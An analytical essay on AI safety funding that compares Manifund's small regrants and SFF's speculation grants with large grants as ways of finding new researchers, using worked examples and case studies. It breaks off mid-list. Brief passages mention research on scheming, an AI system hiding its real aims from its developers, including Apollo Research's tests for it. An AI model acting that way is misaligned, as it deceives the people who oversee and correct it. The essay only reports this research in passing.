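# Small quick grants versus large bets for testing new AI safety researchers

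## How do Manifund regrants and SFF speculation grants work?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of it in-house, and charitable donors pay for much of the rest, including a good deal of the work by independent researchers and small nonprofits. Some funders let a single person approve a few thousand dollars within days, while others review an application for months before giving hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

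The difference matters most for newcomers. Someone who has just finished a degree, or left a software job to try research, has little record for a funder to judge. The funder can pay for a few months of work and judge the results, or wait and back people who have already proven themselves. Trials are cheap, though many will produce nothing useful. Waiting protects the funder's money, but a good researcher may take another job before anyone offers support.

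The slower funders have most of the money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Longview, which advises large donors and makes grants itself, rarely considers anything under $200,000, Manifund wrote in 2025. But Longview also runs a pooled fund for smaller donors that can act on urgent opportunities within days.

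The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations, mainly for the donor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It mainly uses a periodic grant round called the S-Process. Several evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software combines the estimates into a list of grants. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and led to $34.33 million in recommended grants, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. A round takes six to eight months.

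The two best-known quick schemes are SFF's speculation grants, which run alongside its slow round, and the regranting programme of Manifund, a charitable funding platform.

### A Manifund regrant, step by step

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen expert, the regrantor, who decides which people and projects to fund. The model came to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. According to Manifund, the Future Fund's regranting programme gave out around $100 million in six months. Manifund launched its own version in 2023 with about $2 million.

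A donor gives money to Manifund's parent charity, so American donors can claim a tax deduction. The donor then divides the money among regrantors and can later add to the budgets of those who seem to be choosing well. Regrantors look for projects to fund, often by talking to people in their network. Researchers can also post a proposal on Manifund's website, much as on Kickstarter, in the hope that a regrantor will fund it.

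Once the regrantor decides, they write a public explanation of the grant, which the website shows with the regrantor's name, the recipient and the amount. Manifund's staff then check only that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission, and leave the regrantor to judge the quality of the research. After approval, Manifund credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money.

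No committee votes at any point. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which also makes many grants to individuals, works differently: its managers score each proposal, and the fund pays for those whose average score clears a bar. A grantmaker with experience of the LTFF described this in the discussion under Manifund's launch post, and said he did his own best grantmaking in a team. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen replied that coordination has costs, and that he would lean towards speed for grants below roughly $20,000. (The case for letting one person decide comes up in the next section.)

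At launch, Manifund had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It expected to distribute about $2 million over six months, of which an anonymous donor had supplied $1.5 million. The regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's, who were paid. Manifund thought the scheme would best suit people and organisations seeking $1,000 to $200,000, and expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. It sent applicants with sensitive projects to other funders because everything on its site was public.

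Manifund's 2025 terms were narrower and allowed faster grants. It gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and described the typical grant as $5,000 to $50,000 for an early-stage project. It said that when speed matters, money can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund asked regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the role, and mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers. It also steered regrantors away from organisations that had raised more than $1 million, reasoning that Open Philanthropy and others should already know about those.

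For a researcher with no institution, the most useful part of the arrangement may be that Manifund handles the paperwork. Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that usually pays out only to registered charities. An independent researcher who needs a salary for three months cannot receive such a donation directly. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts and administers the money for the researcher. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund acts as the sponsor, gets the grant agreement signed and makes the bank transfer. In 2026 it began offering the same service to people with at least $50,000 of their own to give away. It asks donors for a further 5% towards its running costs.

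Manifund's plans for the 2026 programme depend on how much it raises. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start with. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 regrantors who have done well before and $50,000 each to 20 more. A follow-up post, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, names several dozen candidates and mentions budgets of $50,000, so the terms were still changing.

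### A speculation grant

Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also let one person, called a speculator, approve funding quickly, before the next S-Process round judges the same applicant. That round's verdict affects the speculator's future budget. Tallinn supplies the money. SFF started the scheme in 2022 with about 20 volunteer speculators, who had $4 million between them. By the time SFF advertised it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the pool had grown to about $10 million. In February 2025 it stood at roughly $20 million among some 40 speculators, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A speculator's typical budget was $400,000.

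A speculator's budget is an entry in an SFF spreadsheet that represents how much SFF plans to listen to that speculator's suggestions. Speculators never hold the money themselves.

Applicants use one form to request a speculation grant and apply to the next S-Process round. SFF has no shorter form for urgent requests because the recommenders will examine the full application afterwards. Any speculator can approve a grant alone, though SFF expects them to tell the other speculators.

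In the later round, SFF deducts the speculation grant from the total its recommenders choose. If an organisation has received a speculation grant of Y dollars and the recommenders conclude that it should get Z dollars in total, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y). For example, if the speculation grant was $50,000 and the recommenders settle on a total of $120,000, the organisation receives another $70,000. If they settle on $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets no more. The speculation grant is therefore the least an organisation will receive, and for successful applicants it is mostly an advance on the later award.

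The 2025 results include both cases. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, received a speculation grant of $200,000 and a later award of $258,000, so $58,000 remained to be paid. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000 when the recommenders decided on an award of $85,000. Of the 82 speculation grants on the published list, seven exceeded the later award, by a total of $590,000. The list covers only applicants who received an award in the round, so it omits any speculation grants to applicants the recommenders later turned down.

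### How a speculator's budget grows or shrinks

SFF uses a hypothetical example to explain how a grant affects a speculator's budget. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant, and her budget falls to $150,000. SFF also records an "impact future", a non-binding note that her budget will increase by some amount after the grant is evaluated in the next S-Process round.

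That amount depends on two numbers. One is the value that the recommenders put on the $50,000, measured in "first dollars". SFF treats the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round as worth $1, and every other dollar as worth $1 or less, so a $50,000 grant can't score above $50,000. In the example it scores $33,000, which means that the average dollar to the Beta Institute did about two thirds as much good, in the recommenders' opinion, as the best dollar of the round. If Alice is a recommender herself, SFF excludes her opinions from this calculation.

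The other number is a multiplier, which is the same for every speculator in the round. Tallinn decides the total budget to return to speculators, and SFF divides it by the combined first-dollar value of all the speculation grants under review. If that value were $2 million and Tallinn chose to return $6 million, the multiplier would be 3. In SFF's example the multiplier is also 3, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

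Her budget would have stayed the same if the recommenders had valued the grant at a third of its cost, about $16,700, and shrunk if they had valued it at less.

| Value of the $50,000 grant in first dollars | Amount returned at a multiplier of 3 | Alice's new budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| $16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
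| $50,000 (upper limit) | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The break-even point moves with the multiplier. At a multiplier of 2, Alice would need $25,000 in first dollars to stand still. At 1 she would need the full $50,000, so nearly every speculator's budget would shrink. And because Tallinn's total is a fixed pot, each speculator's return is a share of it: Alice gets less back if the recommenders are more impressed by everyone else's grants. Nothing obliges her to chase a bigger budget, and SFF says outright that she may spend it on things the S-Process is unlikely to value. (What this does to speculators' choices is a matter for the section on criticisms.)

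Manifund has no such formula. Donors and Manifund's staff use their judgement to decide whether a regrantor whose grants look good gets a larger budget the following year.

### Who may apply to SFF, and how fast the money comes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes its speculation grants almost entirely in terms of organisations. *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists the first 24 grants, which ranged from $10,000 to $250,000 and all went to organisations, including several mathematics programmes for school pupils. When someone asked under the forum post *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* whether individuals could apply, the reply was that SFF was "unlikely to be a good fit for most individuals".

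The 2026 rule is a little more open. SFF can recommend grants to charities in most countries and to companies in a few, and independent researchers may apply only after signing an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, according to a March 2026 set of answers from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some individuals have been funded this way. Wentworth's money went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, as did a $130,000 speculation grant for the researcher David Lorell. A third researcher, James Payor, received $210,000 through a different host. But these are large sums for people whom a charity was already willing to host. Someone trying research for the first time would have to find a sponsor before SFF would consider an application.

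Speculation grants also help applicants get into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process round. Under the fund's 2026 terms, an applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place. Recommenders can add an application without one, but this is rare, and over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. A speculator who wants the recommenders to consider an organisation therefore has a reason to approve a grant even if the organisation doesn't need the money soon. That probably explains some of the small speculation grants in the 2025 results that were followed by much larger awards, which seem intended more to get organisations into the round than to test them. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received a speculation grant of $20,000 and then an award of just over $1 million, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $20,000 and then $783,000.

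Manifund regrants are faster than SFF speculation grants, which are much faster than SFF's main round. SFF says a speculator could in principle approve a grant one week after the request, but most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Payment to a charity then typically takes about 20 business days, and checks by the donor-advised fund that holds the money can add one to three months. The whole process therefore realistically takes about two months from application to payment, sometimes more. In the main round, people who applied by the deadline of 22 April 2026 could expect a decision in September and the money before the end of the year.

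### How small are the grants in practice?

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, shows that its regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. The average grant was about $15,400. The dashboard also lists every grant from the most recent cycle, April 2025 to June 2026, when regrantors gave $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in 146 grants. The figures that follow are calculated from that list, which rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

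The median grant of the cycle was about $6,500 and the mean about $13,600. Half the grants were for $5,000 or less, and more than a third were below the $5,000 to $50,000 range that Manifund had advertised. Many of the smallest paid for travel, such as $502 for a researcher to go from China to a conference and $900 for a student to present interpretability work at another conference. The grants most like a paid trial were usually larger. One regrantor gave $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research and software engineering, and another gave $20,000, in two parts, for three months of work on Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models.

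Regrantors often pool their money, so a project may receive more than any single grant. Adding up the grants to each project doesn't change the typical amount much, though. The 146 grants went to 88 projects, and the median project got about $7,500 in total.

Eight projects took about 56% of the cycle's money. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000, Apart Research, which runs a training pipeline for safety researchers, got $115,000, and AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, got $97,000. These four established organisations together took more than a third of the money. Other funders had not overlooked Lightcone, since SFF's recommenders had awarded it $1.3 million in the 2025 round. The other four projects fit the scheme's purpose better, and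 included a young research group in Sydney and a feature film about humanity gradually losing influence to AI.

Marius Hobbhahn, a regrantor who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining regranting budget. He explained in a public note that he had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, the possibility that an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. He said Lightcone was not in that category, but he thought its conference venue was worth supporting anyway. In 2023, Manifund had worried that regrantors might struggle to find enough to fund. Hobbhahn's choice would fit that concern, though he did not give it as his reason.

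SFF's speculation grants are several times larger than Manifund's regrants. The median of the 82 on the 2025 list was $40,000, the mean was about $94,000, and the largest was $520,000. The two schemes are similar mainly in that one person decides on each grant. Manifund's regrants can pay for a poster, a flight or a few months of one person's work, while a speculation grant more often funds an organisation until the S-Process round is finished.

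### Newer quick schemes

Other funders have since made even smaller grants. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 Rapid Grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each, mostly to people from its own courses who needed computing power or paid access to AI models. It has since raised the maximum to $10,000 and aims to decide in about five working days. Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, makes grants of exactly $10,000 on his own judgement and had made ten by July 2026, when Manifund's *Find funding, fast* advertised the scheme. The same post announced a $1 million round from a new project called grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. Lightcone Infrastructure now runs a platform called Lightcone Commons, where evaluators can recommend any organisation without a colleague's agreement and receive 2% of the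 money donors allocate through them. The platform draws applications from Manifund, the LTFF and grantmaking.ai, so a proposal written for one quick funder can now reach several.

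## Why might many small grants find good researchers better than a few large bets?

A small grant lets a funder see how someone works before paying for a year of it. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's 2025 review of Manifund's own grants, describes a six-month project whose goal was to find out whether a new line of research was viable, with important results possibly coming later. Funders can test people the same way. If applications don't show who will be good, a funder can pay many applicants for a few weeks of work, then spend the rest of the money on those who did well.

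### How much does a trial have to reveal?

In a hypothetical case, a funder has $600,000 and a long list of newcomers, one in ten of whom would turn out to be excellent. A year's support costs $100,000 per person.

Without trials, the funder picks six people roughly at random. On average, 0.6 of them are excellent, and about half the time (0.9⁶ = 53%) none are.

Now suppose the funder first gives twenty people $10,000 each, enough for about five weeks. That costs $200,000 and leaves money for four year-long grants. On average, two of the twenty are excellent. If the trial passes 70% of the excellent people and 10% of the other eighteen, an average of 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 people pass, 1.4 of them excellent. In about a fifth of cases more than four people pass and the funder can't support them all, so the average number of excellent people who get a year's support is about 1.25. That is twice as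 many as without trials, and on average it leaves enough money unspent for one more year-long grant.

The 70% and 10% are made up, and generous, so the break-even point is more informative. To match the six untested people, the four people given year-long grants after trials must include at least 0.6 excellent people, or 0.6 / 4 = 15%, up from 10% untested. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:17, so excellent people must pass the trial about 1.6 times as often as everyone else. A trial that passed 40% of the excellent people and 25% of the rest would just meet this threshold.

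### Can five weeks of research show that much?

There doesn't seem to be any published data on how well a short AI safety grant predicts someone's later research. A newcomer may spend most of five weeks reading and setting up experiments, and whether the first idea works is partly luck. But the funder will find out whether the person did roughly what they proposed and can explain what happened. It seems plausible that this is enough for a ratio of 1.6, though the ratio of 7 in the example would be surprising.

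The funder could also read the applications more carefully. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that he recruited five people to assess the biology proposals in his first grants programme. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, while his uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right, but it suggests that knowledgeable readers can see something in an application that others miss. If careful reading raised the excellent share of the six untested grants from 10% to 20%, they would include 1.2 excellent people, nearly as many as the trials found. Trials are therefore most useful when candidates have too little record for even an expert to rank them.

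### Finding people whom central funders miss

Manifund argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so a varied group of regrantors will notice people a central staff would miss. Richardson's best example is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had mentored the researcher Jesse Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, before funding him. An outside donor could know that Hubinger was an expert, but not what he had learned about Hoogland. However, Hubinger got that knowledge from mentoring, not from a small grant.

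Joel Becker, a regrantor who later joined the AI evaluation organisation METR, expected his large professional network to be his main advantage. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he writes that it mattered in only two of his eight grants. One came from asking his contacts for recommendations and the other from something he already knew privately. He suspected that he had met too few people in person that year. He also thought a $50,000 budget was too small for the best leads, such as someone who ought to start an organisation.

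But Becker also says that three of the eight recipients asked for funding only because of him. Prompting people to ask for funding may matter more than having an unusual network, and professional grantmakers can do it too if they have the time.

Another reason to let one person decide, according to Manifund, is that a regrantor acting alone can practise hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes, while a committee might insist on something safer. Alexander's assessors gave three proposals both the highest possible rating and the lowest. A fund that averages scores would rank these in the middle and probably prefer proposals that everyone quite liked. A lone regrantor who gave the top rating could fund one immediately. That is good if the regrantor knows something the others don't, but a sceptic may have spotted a danger (a later section covers harmful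 grants). Becker found that deciding publicly, under his own name, made him examine his reasons harder than he ever had for his own donations.

### Starting months earlier

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues for speed, citing a forecast, AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Manifund concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. This inference is loose, because the three months in the forecast are a gap between companies at one future moment, and a project that starts sooner today may not have anything useful ready by then.

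The 2026 guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* makes a simpler argument. An applicant may be choosing between a grant and a full-time job, so an answer one week sooner can change which they take. The guide is from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, recalled two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower response would probably have lost them.

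Brewer's example comes from the largest funder in the field, so speed doesn't require small grants. But a small grant makes a quick decision less risky, since a funder can skip some checks when only $10,000 is at stake. It can also end what Manifund calls "funder chicken", where each funder waits for another to pay first so that it can save its own money. Becker sometimes made a small grant just to show his interest.

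### A regrantor's first $100,000

Manifund tells donors who would rather trust full-time professionals that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. A new regrantor starts with the few best opportunities they know about, while the professional has already funded the obvious ones. Manifund offers no figures for this, but Becker's experience fits the claim. He expects the quality of one regrantor's grants to fall quickly, because each regrantor sees few opportunities and the early grants therefore look unusually strong.

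If he's right, Manifund should favour funding new regrantors over giving successful ones bigger budgets. Its $5 million plan for 2026 instead sets aside three times as much money for proven regrantors as for the others.

It's also unclear whether a professional grantmaker's last $100,000 is poorly spent. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) says that Coefficient Giving, where he is a managing director, leaves money unspent because its staff run out of time to investigate grants. Its last $100,000 of the year may then be spent nearly as well as its first. If so, regrantors are useful mainly because they add more time to investigate grants.

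Manifund thinks those hours are easier to add through regranting than by enlarging a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage people. Regrantors can keep their day jobs. In its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, Manifund's two-person team reported a waitlist of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week. A small budget also lets a funder test a regrantor without risking much money. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, suggested that Coefficient Giving let many people make microgrants and promote those who choose well. Under a similar proposal, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, reviewers would publish their judgements and the best reviewers might earn their own budgets.

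### Each decision costs time, whatever its size

The trial example does not yet account for evaluators' time. Twenty trials and four year-long grants require 24 decisions, compared with six without trials, and evaluators also need time to read the trial results.

| | Six untested grants | Twenty trials, then up to four grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent people given a year's support, on average | 0.6 | about 1.25 |
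| Decisions | 6 | 24 |
| Excellent people per decision | 0.10 | about 0.05 |

The trials reach about twice as many excellent people per dollar as year-long grants made without trials, but about half as many per decision. A funder with plenty of money and time for 24 decisions would therefore do better to make 24 year-long grants without trials, which would cost $2.4 million and reach 2.4 excellent people on average.

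The trials would catch up only if deciding on each one took less than about two fifths of the time needed for a full grant. Quick schemes try to do this by letting one person decide and keeping the checks light. But Jay K, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, wrote that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or people overseas bring hidden costs. The grantmaking.ai proposal similarly says that large funders often find grants of $5,000 to $50,000 hard to evaluate cost-effectively.

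### The case for fewer, larger recipients

Alexander's programme raised $1.5 million and drew 656 applications. He wanted to answer applicants within a month or two, but had to compare proposals as different as computer simulations of antibiotics and a study of gender norms. The problem persisted in his 2025 round, when he funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

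Alexander also gives a good reason to concentrate money. If a funder gives a dozen organisations $50,000 each, they are very unlikely to all use the last dollar equally well. One might be ten or a hundred times better than another. So an even spread makes sense only to the extent that the funder can't tell which projects are better. Alexander cancelled his five or six least promising grants and gave the money to the project that most of his assessors rated highest.

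He advises people to run a microgrants programme only if they have a comparative advantage, such as attracting applicants whom others don't reach, raising money that wouldn't otherwise be given, or knowing a field well. He thinks everyone else should usually donate to an existing charity, but he tells people who are undecided to lean towards trying a programme. A regrantor who judges work in their own field is also better placed than he was when judging 656 assorted proposals.

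Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research organisation, objects to the small organisations that spreading grants widely can produce. *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (Gooen, 2023) argues that a sizeable organisation can move people quickly to a new project, whereas someone in a tiny one has to resign and apply elsewhere, which can take two to six months or more. A large organisation can also close a failed project and keep its good staff, while a small nonprofit with a single mission tends to find reasons to continue.

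Gooen rejects Manifund's favored comparison with startups. By his figures, the companies backed by the startup incubator Y Combinator since 2005 grew to a combined value of $600 billion, while Apple alone grew from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. This is weak evidence for large bets, since he chose Apple knowing it had succeeded.

He does accept one reason to fund many small groups, which is to discover which ones are worth enlarging. Funders would have to state that aim at the start, encourage the groups to grow, and quickly stop paying for those that don't prove themselves. He didn't think effective altruist funders were doing this. In his experience, they rarely told a weak project to close and instead told it to try another funder, and the project dragged on. In the invented example, the funder has to turn away about seventeen of the twenty people after five weeks, and the savings disappear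 if it keeps extending their grants.

Gooen would rather let new people and ideas prove themselves inside larger organisations. This may be the best reply to the trial argument. One large grant to a training programme such as MATS can pay for many trials, with mentors watching, and requires only one decision from the funder. The programme's staff still have to choose the participants, but that is their full-time job. Gooen still welcomed a new funder, Manifund, in the comments when it launched, and said that funding could use more labour and diversity.

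### Does research on science funding favour spreading?

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) studied Canadian university researchers with grants from the country's natural sciences funding council. Researchers with larger grants had somewhat more publications and citations, but the relationship was weak, so they achieved less per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased didn't reliably achieve more afterwards. Fortin and Currie recommended spreading money across a more diverse set of researchers.

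That finding applies only partly to new AI safety researchers. The Canadian researchers already had university posts, and a modest grant paid for work on top of a salary. A newcomer to AI safety may have no other income, so the first $10,000 might achieve very little if they can't afford to continue. The study compared grants of different sizes to established scientists, and didn't test whether a short grant helps a funder choose among beginners. It is therefore stronger evidence against doubling a well-funded researcher's budget than for running five-week trials.

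### What short grants do to researchers

Gooen says that he finds independent work isolating and expects to develop more slowly because of it. He could accept that for himself, but would hesitate to recommend independent work to junior people. Greg S, who manages a small organisation, replied that such groups can't properly offer parental leave, stable employment or a career path. He wrote that talented outsiders are put off when he explains how a series of short grants funds his organisation. A grant recipient who replied to Becker's post praised Manifund for paying promptly, having once waited nine months past the promised date for another funder's money. These are a few anecdotes, two of them from people who run organisations, but a nine-month delay would ruin a five-week trial.

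Insecurity also affects who applies. An excellent researcher with a job offer may accept a year's support but refuse five weeks' pay. In the invented example, even with the generous 70% and 10% pass rates, the trials lose their advantage if only about one in twenty-five of the people willing to take one is excellent, rather than one in ten. If the trial were less accurate, a smaller drop would be enough.

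Manifund says its regrantors can provide feedback, introductions and mentoring, while staff at larger funders are often too busy with hundreds of grants. But Manifund asks regrantors for a few hours a month, which also have to cover finding people and writing up decisions, so someone who needs weekly supervision will probably have to get it elsewhere.

### The shortage of grantmakers and the money on its way

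Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, and Muehlhauser expects it to distribute around $1 billion from its main donor in 2026. 80,000 Hours also cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public.

Muehlhauser says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably give out over $30 million in the first year. Giving that out in $10,000 grants would take 3,000 approvals, or about twelve every working day. Manifund's thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme. At that rate, matching one such hire would take nearly 200 regrantors working five hours a month each, which is about as much work as six full-time jobs. If grantmakers' hours are scarce, these figures favour large grants.

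Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and some people who replied to his post weren't convinced. Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary recommenders who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons, including that their spending plans don't meet Coefficient Giving's bar or that they are still waiting for its staff's attention. He added that his team now spends more of its time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which is slower than answering applications.

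Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, estimated that there was already one grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety, and doubted that the field needed many more. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the better comparison is with the people who could work on AI safety if funded. Another commenter later posted a rejection email showing that Coefficient Giving had received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaking jobs. Many people therefore want to be grantmakers, and the shortage comes partly from the funder's high standards and from having few managers to train beginners.

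*Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimates expected philanthropic funding at around $50 billion a year and calls for projects big enough to use it. *We need unhobbled donors* instead asks donors to back early, risky work now, arguing that a dollar spent in 2026 can do things that a dollar spent in 2028 cannot. Both can be right, since the small projects of 2026 may be the ones that can use large sums later.

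Coefficient Giving has closed one of its open calls for proposals so its staff have more time to recruit founders. Unknown applicants now have one fewer way to seek funding there, which leaves more of them to small funders.

Much of the new money will also belong to people who could judge research themselves. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been AI lab employees, who had good judgement but no spare cash until now, and it is asking them to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. If such a person splits $100,000 into ten small grants in their own field instead of giving it to a large foundation, they evaluate the research themselves and the foundation's staff don't have to find time to do it.

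## What have the small grants produced?

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund described seven recipients of the grants it considers its greatest successes. It chose them in hindsight, after asking the AI model Claude to rank its past regrants. The seven are about 3.5% of the 201 projects funded by July 2026, so they show what a good outcome looks like but not how often one happens.

| Recipient | Grant | Position beforehand | What followed |
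| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Six months of independent research | Widely used interpretability software, then a post at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | A working demo by one developer | A research tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Established expert on AI consciousness | A finished paper, and later a new organisation, Eleos AI |
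| ChinaTalk | About $37,000, 2023–2024 | Six-year-old newsletter with no outside funding | Five full-time staff |
| Timaeus | $143,200, August 2023 | New research team with no research funding | Several papers, then a merger into Resolution |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Project involving the regrantor himself | A standard test in its subfield |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August–December 2023 | About $2 million from other funders | About forty staff |

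Only the first three were small grants to individuals. They total $34,700, less than 5% of the roughly $740,000 in the table, while WMDP and Apollo account for 71%.

### Three small grants to individuals

Bloom's grant was the closest to a paid trial of a researcher. He set out to study how small models represent their goals when acting in simple grid worlds. Four months later, he wrote in a progress report on Manifund that the work had gone more slowly than expected and that he couldn't claim it had advanced alignment much. Other researchers had made rapid progress with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret. Bloom asked his two main funders whether he could switch to that technique, and they agreed.

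He then wrote his own software for training sparse autoencoders. Manifund credits the grant with his release of SAE Lens, a library many interpretability researchers now use. But he also had a mentor, Neel Nanda, through the MATS training programme, and another funder, Lightspeed, paid for six more months. His funders would have called the grant a disappointment if they had judged only the project he first proposed.

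Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Austin Chen gave its developer, Johnny Lin, a retroactive reward of $2,500 after Lin had built a working version. Chen thought the website was excellent but had little idea whether it would help AI safety, and a commenter doubted that it would, according to Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Lin later dropped the game and worked with Bloom to turn the site into a tool for researchers.

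Chen now calls this one of his most prescient grants. He was right about the developer, though the original idea didn't last. The money can't have paid for much of what followed, because Chen valued the demo at $10,000 to $20,000 of engineering time and Lin won $25,000 elsewhere at about the same time. By February 2024 Lin had spent all his grants and was covering the costs himself. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) then provided funding.

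Long was not a new researcher; he had a philosophy doctorate and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Joel Becker, the regrantor, doubted that Long needed the money, but wanted him to spend less time on interviews and job applications and more on research. In a comment on Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker explained that interviews and applications took about 20 hours a week. He rounded the five-week total of 100 hours up to 120 and paid $60 an hour.

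Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said it helped him finish a paper on whether an AI system's statements about itself can be evidence of its moral status. He was already writing that paper, so the grant probably sped it up. Eleos AI, which he founded a year later, has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The grant covered only five weeks' pay and contributed only a little to Eleos's results, although Becker had wanted Long to consider starting a research group.

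### Larger grants and better-known recipients

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had been running on $35,000 a year while its founder, Jordan Schneider, supported himself mainly by consulting. The regrants let him consult less. ChinaTalk's subscribers had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 by Jesse Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, and Richardson praised its early reporting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But ChinaTalk's original application, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, reported 140% audience growth in the year before, so ChinaTalk would probably have kept growing without Manifund. Its later funders include Coefficient Giving and Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk.

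The WMDP grant paid consultants to write questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use the questions to check whether "unlearning" methods have removed such knowledge from a model. The released benchmark has 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs that centre, approved the $190,000 as a regrantor and is the last author on the paper, as the publication list of its first author, Li, shows. (The next section discusses conflicts of interest.)

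Apollo Research already had substantial support when Manifund's regrantors funded it. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo told Manifund that it also had about $500,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and enough money to pay its existing team for about a year. It wanted the regrants so that it could hire three more people. Manifund admits that this success is less exciting than some of the others.

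Apollo is arguably a better result for SFF's speculators, who backed it before that year's S-Process round closed. It has since built early tests for scheming and examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the speculators put in half a million dollars alongside a much larger Open Philanthropy grant, so their funding was not a cheap test of an unknown researcher.

### Did the Timaeus grant repay the whole programme?

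Manifund's boldest claim is that its first grant to Timaeus justified everything it has spent on regranting. Manifund (2026) treats Timaeus as a startup whose donors own shares in its impact:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, nearly all of it from Manifund's regrantors and SFF.
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund attributes 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
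3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. At that rate of growth, the regrantors' $143,200 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting.

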